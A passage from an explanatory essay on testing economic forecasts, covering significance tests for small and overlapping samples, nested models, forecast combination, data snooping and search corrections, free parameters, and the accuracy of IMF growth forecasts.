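Suppose a test has 21 yearly origins and a five-year horizon, and the loss differences have a mean of 1 squared percentage point and a standard deviation of 2. Treating the 21 values as independent gives a standard error of $2/\sqrt{21} = 0.44$ and a statistic of 2.3, which looks significant. If each loss difference instead behaves like a five-year moving average of independent yearly values, the correlations at one to four years apart are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The long-run variance $\hat\sigma^2$ is then five times the ordinary variance, so the standard error rises to 0.98 and the statistic falls to 1.0.

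Small samples need a further correction, because the estimate of $\hat\sigma^2$ tends to be too low when there are few dates. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed in 1997 to multiply the statistic by a factor below 1:

$$DM^{*} = DM \times \sqrt{\frac{P+1-2h+h(h-1)/P}{P}}$$

They also compare the result with the $t$ distribution, whose fatter tails allow for the uncertainty in $\hat\sigma^2$. With 21 origins and a five-year horizon, the factor is 0.79, which lowers the statistic to 0.8, and using the $t$ distribution raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.09.

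Even these corrections may not be enough. Shin and Schor compare professional forecasters' estimates of current-quarter US growth with a no-change benchmark over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. The original test gives a statistic of 2.79 and the small-sample version 2.76, and both reject equal accuracy. Newer methods allow for dependence between quarters further apart and use a higher threshold, and none of the four they apply rejects equal accuracy. One common version of the test gives a statistic of 2.24 and rejects because its threshold is 1.96. A newer version gives 2.26 but does not reject, because its threshold is about 2.64. Shin and Schor recommend trusting the newer methods when the results differ. A test of five-year forecasts usually has fewer dates and much more overlap between forecasts.

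A significant statistic may also come from how researchers prepared the data. Agyekum, Agyemang and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle*, compared five models with a random walk, which forecasts "no change", for the US dollar's value in Canadian dollars. Only linear regression beat the benchmark significantly, with a statistic of 3.06 over 18 test months. But they forecast monthly averages. If the daily rate follows a random walk and ends March above its March average, the April average will probably be higher than March's too, so a regression on past averages can beat "no change" without predicting changes in the daily rate. Meese and Rogoff had used rates from a single day of each month for the three currencies partly for this reason. The result is also odd because the random forest, which averages many decision trees, had the lowest percentage error of any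 model except the random walk, which implies that linear regression did worse than the random walk on that measure.

### When one model contains the other

The Diebold-Mariano test is biased when the benchmark is a special case of the model, in which case econometricians call the two models nested. For example, a regression that predicts exchange-rate changes from interest rates becomes the random walk benchmark if all its coefficients are zero.

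Suppose the random walk is correct. Its error is then just the unpredictable shock $u$. The larger model estimates coefficients that are really zero, which adds noise $v$ to its forecast and makes its error $u - v$. Since $v$ depends on past data and is unrelated to the new shock, the expected squared errors are:

$$E[e_1^2] = E[u^2], \qquad E[e_2^2] = E[u^2] + E[v^2]$$

If the shock has a standard deviation of 2.5 points and the estimation noise 1 point, the RMSE is 2.5 for the benchmark and 2.69 for the larger model. The larger model is expected to forecast less accurately solely because its parameters have to be estimated. A model with some predictive content may therefore only match the benchmark, and the Diebold-Mariano test would not detect that content.

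Todd Clark and Kenneth West proposed a correction in 2007. The noise $v$ is the gap between the two forecasts, so the researcher can calculate its square and add it back:

$$f_t = e_{1,t}^2 - e_{2,t}^2 + (\hat y_{1,t} - \hat y_{2,t})^2$$

The researcher then divides the mean of $f_t$ by its standard error and rejects the benchmark at the 5 percent level if the result exceeds about 1.64. The test is one-sided because the larger model is at least as accurate as the smaller one when its coefficients are exactly right.

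Engel and Wu (2024), in *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think*, used this correction to rerun the Meese-Rogoff test. Starting in March 1993, they estimated a model on a 240-month rolling window and used it to predict the next monthly change in the exchange rate. The model included real interest rates, inflation, the US trade balance and a measure of global risk. It did not beat the random walk in the early years but beat it strongly in later ones. Engel and Wu attribute the change to central banks' adoption of inflation targets. They treat the yen and the Swiss franc separately because the standard model works poorly for them.

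Like Meese and Rogoff, Engel and Wu gave the model the actual interest rates and risk levels for the month it was predicting. This advantage makes the models' failure in 1983 more convincing and their success in 2024 less so. The test shows that the variables move with the dollar, but nobody could have used this to predict the dollar without knowing next month's variables.

The Clark-West test also differs from the Diebold-Mariano test in its purpose. It tests whether the extra variables would help if the coefficients were known, so a model can pass with a higher RMSE than the benchmark. That result can support a theory, but a finance ministry choosing between two forecasts needs to know which has the smaller error, including estimation noise. Akgün, Pirotte and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Clustered Equal Predictive Ability with Unknown Clusters*, follow Giacomini and White in comparing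 whole forecasting methods and counting estimation noise as part of each method's error. Nested models then need no special correction, provided the researcher estimates them on a rolling window.

### Why 210 errors may be worth only six

Tests of growth forecasts seem to avoid the small-sample problem because they cover many countries. Suppose a researcher uses two methods to forecast growth for 70 countries over 2008–2013, 2009–2014 and 2010–2015, which gives 210 errors per method. The methods have RMSEs of 2.60 and 3.05, so their mean squared errors differ by $9.30 - 6.76 = 2.54$. Suppose also that the loss differences have a standard deviation of 12 squared points. If all 210 were independent, the standard error would be $12/\sqrt{210} = 0.83$ and the test statistic would be 3.1, which is highly significant.

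But the countries share global shocks. If a recession hits most of them in 2009, the method that happens to forecast lower growth gains almost everywhere at once. Suppose the correlation between any two countries' loss differences in the same window is 0.2. The variance of the average over 70 countries is then:

$$\frac{12^2}{70}\,\big(1 + 69 \times 0.2\big) = 30.4$$

With independent countries, it would be 2.1. If the three windows did not overlap, the standard error of the overall mean would be $\sqrt{30.4/3} = 3.2$. But neighbouring windows share four of their five years, and the first and last share three. If the loss differences have correlations equal to these overlaps, 0.8 and 0.6, the standard error is 5.0 and the statistic is 0.5. The 210 errors therefore estimate the mean about as precisely as six independent ones would, since $(12/5.0)^2$ is 5.8. Even with 1,000 countries, the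 standard error would still be 4.9.

The usual remedy for shared shocks is to cluster by year. The researcher averages the loss differences within each forecast origin and calculates the standard error from the spread of those averages, of which there are only three here. If the windows did not overlap, this would give a standard error of about 3.2, which would be roughly correct. With overlapping windows, the averages lie close together because they cover mostly the same years, and the clustered standard error would typically be about 1.6. That is twice the naive figure but a third of the correct one. With three clusters, the $t$ distribution has only two degrees of freedom, so the threshold is 4.3 instead of 1.96. A better design uses forecast windows that don't overlap, although this leaves very few of them.

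Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues (2020), in *Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data*, simulated the problem with equally accurate forecasters, so a correct test would reject in 5 percent of samples. With ten periods, a test that treated countries as independent rejected in 48 percent of samples with 10 countries and 80 percent with 100. Adding periods did not improve its performance. The version robust to shared shocks, which in these simulations amounts to clustering by period, rejected in 8 to 10 percent of samples with ten periods and close to 5 percent with 50 or more. The correlation between any two simulated countries was roughly 0.6, so the distortion is larger than in the example above, but there was no overlap.

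IMF and OECD forecasts of next year's growth for 29 countries from 1998 to 2016 had mean absolute errors that differed by 0.003 points. The difference in overall accuracy was not significant in any test. However, the loss differences moved together strongly across countries, especially around the financial crisis.

In a last exercise, they used an algorithm to sort the countries into two groups by their loss differences, and every test then found significant differences. Their 2026 work undermines that finding. When an algorithm sorts countries by which forecaster did better, the groups differ by construction, even if the sorting only picked up noise. In simulations of 80 countries where the forecasts were equally accurate, Akgün and colleagues found that the ordinary test for such groups wrongly rejected equal accuracy in 98 to 100 percent of samples. Their new test, which allows for the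 sorting, did so in 4 to 6 percent. The same problem arises when a researcher notices in the results that a method did well in Asia and then tests it on Asian countries. Researchers can safely use groups such as income levels or regions only if they choose them before seeing the forecast errors.

### Combining two forecasts

A method that does not beat a benchmark may still be useful in combination with it. Suppose two unbiased forecasts have error standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and the errors have correlation $\rho$. A weighted average that puts weight $w$ on forecast 1 has error variance:

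$$\sigma_c^2 = w^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_2^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

If the errors are uncorrelated, the last term vanishes, and the best weights are proportional to the inverse of each variance. For RMSEs of 2.60 and 3.05, this puts 58 percent of the weight on the better forecast:

$$w = \frac{3.05^2}{2.60^2+3.05^2} = 0.58, \qquad \sigma_c = \sqrt{\frac{2.60^2\times 3.05^2}{2.60^2+3.05^2}} = 1.98$$

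The combined forecast's error is 24 percent lower than that of the better single forecast, because independent errors often have opposite signs and partly cancel.

Two forecasts of the same outcome rarely have independent errors, however. If an earthquake cuts a country's growth by 2 points a year, every forecast made before it is 2 points too high. Let $s$ be the part of growth that nobody could have predicted at the forecast origin, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ the forecasters' own avoidable mistakes. The errors are $e_1 = a_1 - s$ and $e_2 = a_2 - s$. If the avoidable mistakes are unrelated to each other and to the shock, the correlation between the errors is:

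$$\rho = \frac{\text{Var}(s)}{\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

A shock with a standard deviation of 2 points gives $\rho = 4/(2.60 \times 3.05) = 0.50$. No combination could then have an RMSE below 2, because averaging does nothing to a shock that is the same in both errors. The table shows the RMSE of the combination for different correlations and weights:

| Correlation of errors | Best weights | Inverse-variance weights | Equal weights |
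|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.41 | 2.42 | 2.45 |
| 0.8 | 2.59 | 2.65 | 2.68 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the best combination is only 7 percent better than the better forecast alone. At 0.8, the gain almost disappears, and inverse-variance weights do worse than the better forecast alone.

Uncorrelated errors would be surprising, because some growth is unpredictable and all forecasters miss that part. Their avoidable mistakes would have to be negatively correlated by just enough to cancel this shared error. The Rome group's report that the errors of the Fitness method and the IMF are independent therefore deserves a close look.

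The best weights also depend on variances and correlations that the forecaster must estimate from errors observed before the forecast origin. Equal weights need no such estimates, and at correlations of 0 and 0.5 they do at most 0.04 points worse than the best weights in the table. Meese and Rogoff tried estimated weights on their one-month-ahead exchange-rate forecasts. Combining all seven forecasts never improved on the random walk. Some pairs did, but none for more than one exchange rate.

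## Why do free parameters undermine the test?

The weights in a combined forecast are free parameters, meaning numbers or settings that the theory does not fix and that someone must estimate or choose. Almost every forecasting method has some. Estimating them from limited data makes the forecasts less accurate, and a clean out-of-sample test will show this loss. But if someone chooses them by their score on the test outcomes, the forecasts look more accurate than they are, and readers cannot detect this from the scores.

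### Coefficients, tuning settings and researchers' choices

Suppose an economist forecasts five-year growth with a regression on investment, schooling and past growth. The coefficients measure how much expected growth rises with each of these, and a computer finds them by minimising the error on the training data.

If the economist shrinks the coefficients, the strength of the shrinkage is a tuning setting. The computer can't set it by minimizing the training error, because that error is always smallest with no shrinkage.

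The economist also chooses, among other things, the list of countries, the threshold for dropping countries with poor data, the estimation window, the first forecast origin, the error measure and the benchmark. Few people would count these choices as parameters of the model, but each can change the result. Six choices with three options each give $3^6 = 729$ versions of the same test. Real searches can be this large. The title of one paper in the dispute over economic complexity refers to 729 new measures.

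Even the significance test has a free parameter. One common version of the Diebold-Mariano test requires choosing how many neighbouring dates to allow for when estimating the long-run variance. The software by Shin and Schor offers four rules for this choice, which give 3, 4, about 6 and 9 when there are 40 forecast dates.

### Noise, bias and variance

Estimated coefficients cost accuracy because they depend on the sample. Hellwig (2018), in *Overfitting in Judgment-based Economic Forecasts*, shows this by splitting the squared error into three parts. Let growth be $y = g(x) + \varepsilon$, where $g(x)$ is the best possible forecast from the predictors $x$ and $\varepsilon$ is a shock that they can't predict. The forecaster estimates a rule $f_T$ on a training sample $T$. Another sample would have given a slightly different rule, and $\bar f$ is the average over all the samples that might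 have occurred. The forecast error is then:

$$y - f_T(x) = \varepsilon + \big(g(x) - \bar f(x)\big) + \big(\bar f(x) - f_T(x)\big)$$

Squaring this gives three squares and three cross-products. The cross-products average to zero, because the shock is unrelated to the training sample and because $f_T$ equals $\bar f$ on average. This leaves:

$$E\big[(y - f_T)^2\big] = \underbrace{\text{Var}(\varepsilon)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{E\big[(g-\bar f)^2\big]}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{E\big[(\bar f - f_T)^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}$$

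No method can remove the noise. Bias comes from leaving out predictors that matter or giving the rule the wrong shape, while variance comes from fitting chance patterns in one sample. Adding a predictor usually lowers the bias and raises the variance, so whether it improves the forecast depends on the sample size.

Suppose 49 uncorrelated predictors each raise growth by 0.2 points when they are one standard deviation above average. Random shocks to growth have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the economist has 200 past cases. Leaving out a predictor adds $0.2^2 = 0.04$ to the expected squared error. Estimating its coefficient adds about $3^2/200 = 0.045$, so including the predictor makes the forecast slightly worse on average.

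The economist can also multiply each estimated coefficient by a number $c$ below 1. This adds $(1-c)^2 \times 0.04$ in bias and $c^2 \times 0.045$ in variance, and the sum is smallest at $c = 0.04/(0.04+0.045) = 0.47$.

| Regression | Noise | Bias | Variance | Expected squared error | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No predictors | 9 | 1.96 | 0 | 10.96 | 3.31 |
| All 49 predictors | 9 | 0 | 2.21 | 11.21 | 3.35 |
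| All 49, with coefficients multiplied by 0.47 | 9 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 10.04 | 3.17 |

The regression with all the right predictors does worst. With 2,000 cases, its variance would fall to about 0.22 and it would easily beat the regression with no predictors. The shrunken version does best here, but the value 0.47 depends on the true size of the effects, which the economist has to estimate.

Hellwig simulated an outcome that depended on 49 correlated predictors plus a random error, then estimated 50 regressions, from one with no predictors to one with all 49, and scored each on a separate test sample. When the estimation sample was large, the full regression forecast best. When the estimation sample was small, the best regression used only some of the predictors, and the full regression forecast worse than the one with no predictors, even though it contained exactly the right variables. Because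 Hellwig chose the noise and the sample size, the simulation shows that this reversal can happen, but not how often it does.

To measure the overfitting, Hellwig used a method from the statistician John Copas (1983), which regresses the outcomes on the forecasts:

$$y = \alpha + \beta \hat y + \eta$$

A slope $\beta$ below 1 means that the forecasts vary too much and would improve if pulled towards the average. Copas showed that when an ordinary regression forecasts new data, the slope is below 1 on average. In Hellwig's simulation, forecasts from the small sample needed shrinking by about half, and by more when the regression had more predictors.

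Hellwig applies the same reasoning to human judgement. An economist who knew 40 years of history for 190 countries would have seen only 1,520 non-overlapping five-year growth rates, and would interpret them with a mental model too complex to write down. Hellwig finds the same signs of overfitting in the IMF's longer-range forecasts.

An out-of-sample test remains valid for a model with many free parameters if the economist estimates the coefficients only on earlier data. The variance of those estimates then produces larger errors in the test, so the method correctly receives a poor score.

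### The best of many worthless variants

The test fails when the researcher uses it to choose. Suppose a researcher scores $K$ variants of a method, none of which is truly better than the benchmark. Let $Z_k$ be the measured advantage of variant $k$ divided by its standard error. Each $Z_k$ then follows the standard normal curve around zero. If the variants are independent, the expected score of the best one is:

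$$E\Big[\max_k Z_k\Big] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\, K\, \varphi(z)\, \Phi(z)^{K-1}\, dz$$

Here $\varphi$ is the height of the normal curve and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability of a score below $z$. For the best score to be $z$, one of the $K$ variants must score $z$ and the other $K-1$ must score less.

The table gives the results for several values of $K$. The last column is based on an assumed benchmark RMSE of 3 points and an assumed standard error of 0.5 for the difference in mean squared error.

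| Variants tried | Expected score of the best, in standard errors | Chance that at least one passes a one-sided 5 percent test | RMSE of the best at that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 3.00 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 40% | 2.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 99% | 2.78 |
| 729 | 3.15 | nearly 100% | 2.72 |

A researcher who tried 729 worthless variants and reported the best could expect an RMSE 9 percent below the benchmark's. On new outcomes, the expected advantage would be zero. Even a small search can mislead, since the first ten variants produce about half the apparent gain from all 729.

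White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, compares data snooping to a newsletter swindle. The swindler tells half of a large group that the stock market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall, then repeats this with only those who got the correct prediction. Starting with 10,240 people, the swindler would have ten left after ten weeks, each of whom had seen ten correct predictions.

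Real variants are rarely independent, because they use mostly the same data and formulas. *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (2026), a paper on picking the best of many investment strategies, suggests that a model in which every pair of strategies has the same correlation $\rho$ may be more realistic. Each score is then the sum of a shared part $C$ and a separate part $U_k$:

$$Z_k = \sqrt{\rho}\, C + \sqrt{1-\rho}\, U_k$$

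The shared part of the score is the same for every variant and averages zero, so the researcher gains only by choosing among the separate parts. The correlation $\rho$ between variants therefore multiplies the best variant's expected score by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. At a correlation of 0.8, the best variant's expected score is 0.69 standard errors for 10 variants, 1.12 for 100 and 1.41 for 729.

But the shared part averages zero only over many tests. If the test years happen to suit the general approach, all the variants will look good together. With 100 variants at a correlation of 0.8, the best one still passes the 5 percent test about 28 percent of the time. A result that holds up under every small change to the method may therefore be the same lucky result counted 100 times.

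Some recent papers replace $K$ with an effective number of independent variants. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) divides $K^2$ by the sum of the squared correlations between all pairs, including each variant's correlation of 1 with itself. Another formula is $K/(1+(K-1)\rho)$. For 100 variants with a correlation of 0.8, the two formulas give 1.6 and 1.2 effective variants. But the expected best score is 1.12, which would take nearly five independent variants to produce, so using either number in the best-of-$K$ calculation would correct for too little.

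*Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026) studies programs that search for trading strategies automatically and must clear a bar that rises with the number of attempts. If the bar used the effective number of attempts, a program could lower it by submitting many near-copies of one strategy. The paper therefore uses the full count during the search and calculates the effective number only afterwards.

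*The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) proves that the expected best score among $K$ variants is at most $\sqrt{2 \ln K}$ standard errors, however correlated they are. For 729 variants, that limit is 3.6. The paper also argues that "the number of trials" does not exist as a quantity when researchers pick each variant after seeing how the previous ones did, as they usually do. This seems right for most economic research. An economist who looks at a chart of past growth and drops a formula that obviously won't fit has tried a variant without scoring it.

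### Fixing the settings before the test

The simplest remedy is to fix every setting, including the country list, the window and the benchmark, before scoring anything. When theory gives no guidance on a setting, the researcher can choose it on validation years, as Chi and colleagues did with their neural network. The winning variant still wins partly by luck, but that luck affects only the validation scores.

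A test period protects against overfitting only the first time it is used. If a researcher gets a poor score, changes the method and tries again on the same years, those years have become validation data. Growth economists have studied the same few decades for a long time, so hardly any of those years can still serve as an unseen test.

### Correcting for the search

If a search has already used the test data, the researcher can still ask whether the best variant is better than luck would produce. White's reality check does this with a bootstrap, which estimates the effect of chance by resampling the data. It takes four steps:

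1. For each variant $k$ and forecast date $t$, subtract the variant's loss from the benchmark's loss. Average the differences over the $n$ dates to get $\bar d_k$, which is positive if the variant did better.
2. Record the best result, $V = \max_k \sqrt{n}\,\bar d_k$.
3. Build 500 or more artificial histories by drawing blocks of consecutive dates at random, using the same dates for every variant. In each history $b$, calculate the variants' new averages $\bar d^{\,*}_{k,b}$ and the best result after removing the original advantage:

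$$V^*_b = \max_k \sqrt{n}\,\big(\bar d^{\,*}_{k,b} - \bar d_k\big)$$

4. The p-value is the share of artificial histories in which $V^*_b$ exceeds $V$.

Subtracting $\bar d_k$ makes every variant exactly as good as the benchmark, so $V^*_b$ measures how well the best variant does by luck. Drawing the same dates for every variant preserves the correlations between variants, so the researcher doesn't need to estimate an effective number of them.

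White tried it on daily returns of the S&P 500 share index. He estimated 3,654 regressions, one for every combination of three from 29 indicators of the kind commodity traders calculate from past prices. The benchmark forecast was the average past return. Over 758 days from June 1991 to May 1994, the best combination predicted the market's direction correctly 54.7 percent of the time, against 50.8 percent for the benchmark.

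That combination had a p-value of 0.0036 when treated as the only model tried, which most researchers would consider strong evidence. The reality check, which accounts for the other models tried, raised the p-value to 0.20. When models were compared on squared errors, the best combination had an RMSE only 0.6 percent lower than the benchmark's, and the reality check raised its p-value from 0.11 to 0.37.

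The Bonferroni correction, the usual simple method, multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. Here that gives 13, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The reality check is less severe because the combinations' forecasts were highly correlated. White found that the p-value rose only slowly as the search went on.

White's reality check treats every variant as equal to the benchmark, so poor variants with erratic errors can raise $V^*_b$ and keep the test from detecting a good one. In 2005, Peter Hansen addressed this with a test of superior predictive ability, which divides each variant's advantage by its standard error and stops treating clearly worse variants as equal to the benchmark. Adding bad variants therefore weakens his test much less.

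Both tests need many forecast dates and a record of every variant, including the ones the researcher abandoned. A test of five-year growth with 21 yearly origins contains only about four five-year blocks, and reshuffling four blocks gives little evidence of whether a result is due to luck. Adding countries helps little because they share shocks.

Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011) compare models without a benchmark. Their model confidence set starts with all the candidates and removes the worst one at a time until the test detects no difference among the rest. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) looks for periods in which one inflation forecast beat another, and uses a bootstrap to account for searching many periods and horizons.

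*Sequential Scoring Rule Evaluation for Forecast Method Selection* (2025) presents a method for comparing forecasts repeatedly as new data arrive. It uses e-variables, which are non-negative numbers that average at most 1 if the benchmark is at least as accurate as its rival, so a large value is evidence against the benchmark. The method limits the chance of even one false rejection across all the comparisons. It would suit a running comparison with the IMF, though results would come slowly with a five-year horizon.

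### Searching over the split or the window

Even a researcher with a single model can search for a favorable result by varying the date that divides the training data from the test data. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, calculated the effect for a model with one more coefficient than the benchmark. If the extra coefficient has no predictive value and the researcher tries every split between 10 and 90 percent of the sample and reports the best result, a test at the 5 percent level rejects the benchmark 15 percent of the time. If the researcher tries only splits between 80 and 90 percent, the rejection rate is still above 10 percent.

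Under these conditions, the most favourable split tends to come late in the sample, because chance affects the results more when the test period is short. A real advantage, by contrast, is easiest to detect with an early split and a long test period. Hansen and Timmermann propose using the smallest p-value over all the splits, but requiring it to be about 1 percent or less for an overall significance level of 5 percent.

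Rossi and Inoue (2012) make the same point about the estimation window in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*. They list several exchange-rate studies that followed Meese and Rogoff and used windows ranging from 10 to 26 years. Most studies report results for only one window, so a researcher may have tried several and published the best, or tried only one and missed a real advantage that a different window would have shown.

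Rossi and Inoue calculate the test statistic for every window size in a range, for example 15 to 85 percent of the sample, and use either the largest value or the average, with critical values that allow for the search. Correcting for a search can strengthen the evidence for a method as well as weaken it. When they applied their approach to exchange-rate models, the evidence that the models could beat a random walk became stronger, in several cases because of short windows that earlier studies had not tried.

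### The case for zero parameters

The Rome group's method is designed to leave no parameters to choose. Pietronero and colleagues describe a key feature of Economic Fitness as going "in a sense, from 100 parameters to zero parameters". They argue that combining many variables in different units to assess a country's competitiveness could require more than a hundred weights, and that choosing them would make the result subjective. They instead use only data on exports by product, which customs authorities record in the same categories everywhere. A fixed formula turns these data into a score, with no weights fitted to growth.

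They also limit the forecast to two variables, Fitness and GDP per capita, because a method that looks for similar past cases finds few close matches when it has to match on many variables. They call the limited data a strategic choice.

A method with no free parameters has no estimated coefficients to add variance and no settings that a researcher can adjust until the result looks good. Other researchers can also repeat the calculation more easily. But such a method isn't necessarily accurate. A forecast of "no change" also has no free parameters, and the error of the regression without predictors in the table above comes entirely from bias.

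A method with no coefficients fitted to growth still depends on the researcher's choices. Someone has to decide how much of a product a country must export to count as competitive in it, and which past countries are similar enough to use in the growth forecast. Pietronero and colleagues report an example from the rival Economic Complexity Index (ECI), which also has no coefficients fitted to growth. In February 2019, the two creators of the ECI had separate websites that were meant to use the same data and formula. For 2016, one ranked China 33rd and Saudi Arabia 29th, while the other ranked China 18th and Saudi Arabia 50th. Neither site explained the difference, and the most likely cause is how each group prepared the data.

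The formula is a choice too. Pietronero and colleagues call it naive to hope for one algorithm that suits every problem, and recommend designing each algorithm around the structure of its data. This doesn't undermine a growth test if the designers looked only at exports. But if they had compared several formulas and kept the one that forecast growth best, the best-of-$K$ calculation would apply in full, even if none of the formulas had any parameters.

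### More than 800 parameters held in check

The opposite approach is to use many parameters and restrain them. *An Econometric Model of International Long-Run Growth Dynamics* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2019) uses more than 800 parameters to model GDP per capita in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. The journal version appeared in 2022 as *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting*. In the model, countries share a global trend and drift around it, some in groups that move together.

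A country's record alone can't determine that many parameters, so the researchers use priors, which are probability distributions set for the parameters before estimation. Countries also share distributions that the data help to shape, so the model pulls a country with a short or erratic record towards what is typical elsewhere. This is the same idea as multiplying the coefficients by 0.47 in the earlier example.

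To see the effect of this sharing, Müller and colleagues also forecast each country from its own history alone. These forecasts usually had much wider ranges for growth over the next 50 years. The median forecasts had South Korea more than six times as rich as the United States in 100 years, because they extended South Korea's rapid growth. But a narrower range isn't necessarily more accurate, so this comparison shows only that the shared model gives more plausible forecasts.

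They also ran a backtest from 1977, 1987 and 1997, with horizons of 20 to 40 years. For each country, they checked where actual income relative to the global trend fell within the model's forecast range. If the model is right, a quarter of the outcomes should fall in each quarter of the range. For the forecasts starting in 1977, about half fell in the lowest quarter, so the model had been too optimistic. For those starting in 1987 and 1997, the outcomes matched the forecast ranges reasonably well. The test measures whether the model's forecast ranges reflect its uncertainty correctly, not whether it would beat a naive benchmark.

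One of the 800 parameters, which measures how much the global growth rate drifts over the decades, has a disproportionately large effect on the long-range forecasts. The 118 years of data contain almost no information about it. When Müller and colleagues shifted its prior up or down by half, both the median forecast and the width of the range changed. They defend the original prior on the grounds that it covers the 25-year growth rates seen in rich countries over the whole period to 2017. This is sensible for a forecast made in 2017, but in a backtest from 1977 the prior includes information from the following 40 years.

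The number of parameters therefore matters less to the validity of a test than when researchers set them and on what data. In the best-of-$K$ calculation, $K$ is the number of variants scored on the test outcomes, not the number of coefficients in each one. A model with 800 parameters counts as one variant if they were all set on data from before the forecast origin, while a formula with no parameters counts as 729 if someone picked it from 729 candidates by their test scores.

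The number of free parameters affects a method's accuracy, which a clean test already measures. It also affects how far outsiders can trust the test, because they usually can't check when a researcher chose a threshold or a window. A method with few settings leaves them less to take on trust, which is the best argument for the Rome group's rule.

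## How accurate are the IMF's growth forecasts?

An outsider can't rerun the forecasts in the World Economic Outlook (WEO), because IMF economists make them largely by judgement. But anyone can measure the forecasts' accuracy using the IMF's archive of past forecasts. Most of the evaluations come from the IMF itself or from its Independent Evaluation Office, which reviews the IMF's work separately from its management. They assess forecasts of growth in total GDP at constant prices, not GDP per capita.

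### How the IMF makes a forecast

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office reports in *The WEO Forecasting Process* (2014) that each round of World Economic Outlook (WEO) forecasts takes three to four months. A committee of IMF departments first discusses the world economy, with the help of a global model, and the WEO team sends the resulting starting conditions to the country desks. Each desk, a small team of economists that follows one country, combines these conditions with information from the government and other forecasters. The WEO team then checks that the forecasts are consistent with each other. For example, countries' current account balances (roughly, what each earns abroad minus what it spends there) should add up to about zero, because one country's surplus is another's deficit. The Executive Board, which represents the member governments, sees the forecasts twice before publication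 but does not formally endorse them.

Desk economists told the office that they rely mainly on spreadsheets, judgement and the government's own forecasts. They use econometric models much less, especially for low-income countries, where data are scarce.

Forecasts for three to five years ahead also depend on potential output, the level of GDP that an economy can sustain. Estimates of it are unstable. *Medium-Term Forecasts* (2014), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, reports that the IMF put US potential output growth in 1998 at 2.3 percent in spring 1998, 4.3 percent in spring 2010 and 3.5 percent in spring 2012. The office also found that no committee checked the three-to-five-year forecasts for consistency across countries, and that desk economists often saw little incentive to look for better methods. The IMF therefore puts less effort into these forecasts than into its shorter-term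 ones, although they matter most for the dispute over Economic Fitness.

Every forecast assumes a set of policies. Hellwig notes that for low-income countries, these often include measures the government agreed to under an IMF programme. If the government then drops the measures, it is hard to say whether the forecast was wrong. Forecasts can also depend on assumptions about events. The IMF (2026) published its April forecasts a few weeks after war broke out in the Middle East. It projected global growth of 3.1 percent for 2026 and added scenarios in which the war lasts longer or spreads. The error in the 3.1 percent forecast will partly depend on how the war went.

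The IMF also tells its economists to forecast the most likely outcome, not the average one. Suppose a country grows by 4 percent in nine years out of ten and shrinks by 6 percent in the tenth. The most likely outcome is 4 percent, but average growth is 3 percent. These are the results of always making the same forecast:

| Forecast | Average overprediction | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 percent (most likely) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.16 |
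| 3 percent (average) | 0 | 1.8 | 3.00 |

An economist who follows the instruction perfectly will look too optimistic and lose on RMSE, but do much better on MAE. Real growth often has this lopsided shape. *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Growth Forecasts* (Celasun, Lee and colleagues, 2021) attributes it to disasters, wars and crises, which are more common than equally large windfalls. This may help explain why the IMF trailed the Rome group's method by more on RMSE than on MAE.

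Despite these complications, the WEO's broad coverage and its record of forecasts published in advance make it a convenient benchmark. *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) builds its forecast ranges around the WEO's figures because earlier studies had shown that they compare well with other sources. In a 2006 survey, almost 88 percent of country officials considered the WEO the benchmark for assessing economic prospects.

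### This year and next year

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The Quality of IMF Forecasts* (2014) covers forecasts for the current and following year from 1990 to 2011. Overpredictions were more common in the 1990s and underpredictions in the mid-2000s. An earlier evaluation found systematic optimism because it stopped in 2003, but the bias over the whole period was quite small.

The office also separated recessions from other years. The table shows by how many percentage points the median spring forecast overpredicted the next year's growth between 1991 and 2011. A negative number means growth was higher than forecast.

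| Countries | All years | Recessions | Other years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.29 | 6.27 | 0.00 |
| Advanced | 0.30 | 4.14 | 0.00 |
| Emerging and developing | 0.04 | 6.50 | −0.30 |
| Low-income | 0.50 | 7.03 | 0.11 |

The office concluded that the optimism came mostly from a failure to predict recessions, not from a consistent institutional bias. The first claim is clearly right, but the table is weaker evidence for the second. Sorting years by their outcomes makes any forecaster look too optimistic in the bad years. In the example above, a constant forecast of 3 percent has no bias, yet it overpredicts by 9 points in the bad year and underpredicts by 1 point in every other year. Removing recessions could also make an optimistic forecaster look unbiased.

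Neither the IMF nor private forecasters predicted the start of recessions well. The office suggests that incentives at the IMF may partly explain its misses. Desk economists have to justify forecasts that differ from other forecasters', and may expect more blame for predicting a recession that never comes than for wrongly predicting a boom. An IMF forecast of recession could also help cause one.

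Celasun and colleagues found almost no bias in the IMF's current-year and next-year forecasts over 2004–2017, apart from some optimism about low-income countries. For the typical advanced economy, the RMSE was about 0.7 points for current-year forecasts made in autumn and about 1.8 points for next-year forecasts made in spring. For the typical emerging or low-income country, the corresponding figures were 1.2 to 1.5 points and slightly above 2 points.

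They left out 2009 and years of major natural disasters and cross-border wars because they wanted to learn from errors that better forecasting practice could have avoided. This is reasonable for their purpose, but it understates the errors that users of the forecasts faced.

### Comparison with other forecasters

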